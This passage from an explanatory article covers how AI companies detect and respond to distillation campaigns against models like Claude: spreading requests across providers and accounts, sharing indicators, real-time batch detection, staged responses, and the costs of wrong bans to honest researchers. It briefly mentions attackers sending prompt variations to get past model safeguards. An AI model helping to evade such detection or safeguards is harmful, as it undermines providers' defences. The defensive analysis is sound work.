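Cloud platforms make it harder to link accounts to a single operation. The networks spread their requests among the companies that offer Claude, and each company may see only its own customers' names, cards and addresses. Moonshot's campaign, for instance, was harder to recognize as one operation because it used several access routes and account types.

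A distiller can also switch to a less defended provider. The September government advisory already describes harvesting from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

### Sharing indicators between companies

Companies can share what they find, so that when one bans a network, others can look for the same operators before they have sent many requests. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. An indicator might be a prompt template, an IP address or a payment card that several fraudulent accounts used. OpenAI passed information about the July campaign to groups including the Frontier Model Forum, and said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability.

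Antitrust law complicates information sharing because the companies are competitors. They are unsure what current guidance allows them to share, according to unnamed people cited in The Slop News' *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing center, partly to address distillation.

It also creates a privacy problem. A company could send hashes of IP addresses instead of the addresses themselves, but IPv4 addresses, which are still common, have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a recipient could hash them all and look up the originals. Some cryptographic methods reveal only the entries two companies have in common, but they are more complicated to run.

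When companies share information, they can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly lists a research group's network address and others act on it without checking, the group could lose access to several leading models at once.

### Acting before the harvest is complete

Javaheri and colleagues consider real-time batch-level defenses a very important direction for research. Unlike altering single responses, judging requests together leaves every answer unchanged for customers the provider does not suspect. It could also catch distillers who use the teacher model only to grade a student model's outputs, and attackers who send many variations of a prompt to find one that gets past a model's safeguards.

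They judged from public reports that existing batch-level defenses probably detect campaigns only in hindsight. Anthropic's bans within two hours suggest that this has started to change. But at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, when Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a distiller could have collected about 250,000 in two hours.

Comparing accounts immediately could reveal harvesting much sooner. If 2,000 accounts each send ten requests an hour, a detector that waits until one account has sent 100 requests will take ten hours to act, by which time the accounts will have collected 200,000 answers. A detector that pools related requests across accounts and needs 1,000 of them can act after three minutes.

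In practice, the software isn't told which requests are related. It would have to compare each new prompt with recent ones from all accounts, update the score of any cluster it seems to belong to, and decide what to do before the teacher finishes answering. Javaheri and colleagues point out that distillers use many accounts in different places, which makes related requests hard to link. No published test shows how well such a system would work on a large provider's traffic.

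A real-time system can respond in stages before banning anyone. In the invented example above, a provider might limit the cluster's request rate when the probability of harvesting reaches 29%, ask for proof of identity at 86%, and close the accounts only after a person has reviewed the case. The early steps slow a real campaign, and a wrongly suspected customer can recover from them.

### What detection costs honest customers

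Identity checks burden some honest customers more than others. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited these routes most. Many users of these routes are students, independent researchers and new companies, who may find it hardest to produce the right documents.

Comparing accounts to find a network also requires the provider to collect and keep prompts, payment details, addresses and hours of use from all customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. If Anthropic can use request metadata to identify individual researchers at DeepSeek, it could also use it to identify a journalist or a company's employees. Summaries without identifying details, as in Clio, reduce how much staff have to read, but the provider still has to process the conversations.

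Neither company has published how often its bans are wrong. If 1% of bans were mistaken, a provider that closes 10,000 accounts a week would wrongly close about 100. Banning whole networks can increase the harm, because an honest account may share an office connection, university network or reseller with fraudulent ones. An honest customer loses one answer when a request is blocked, but a ban can shut down a business that has built its product on the model.

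Researchers are at particular risk of being flagged, since some do train models on a provider's outputs. The Allen Institute's Olmo models, which outside scientists use to study training, were trained partly on outputs from closed models, according to Interconnects. An academic who collects 50,000 answers to one type of problem would be hard to distinguish from a small distiller, and in some cases may be breaking the same terms of service.

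Blocking distillers also costs the provider revenue. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, Anthropic gave up $5 million for every trillion tokens of distillers' traffic it turned away.

Advance approval could prevent some mistaken bans. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) notes that developers already authorize distillation in some cases, such as models for the life sciences, and says it does not want to discourage legitimate use. A provider could let researchers register a project and state how much data they need, then exempt their accounts from automatic bans. This would help a university group building a dataset, but it would be less useful to someone testing the provider's claims about its model, because the provider would know which account to treat well.
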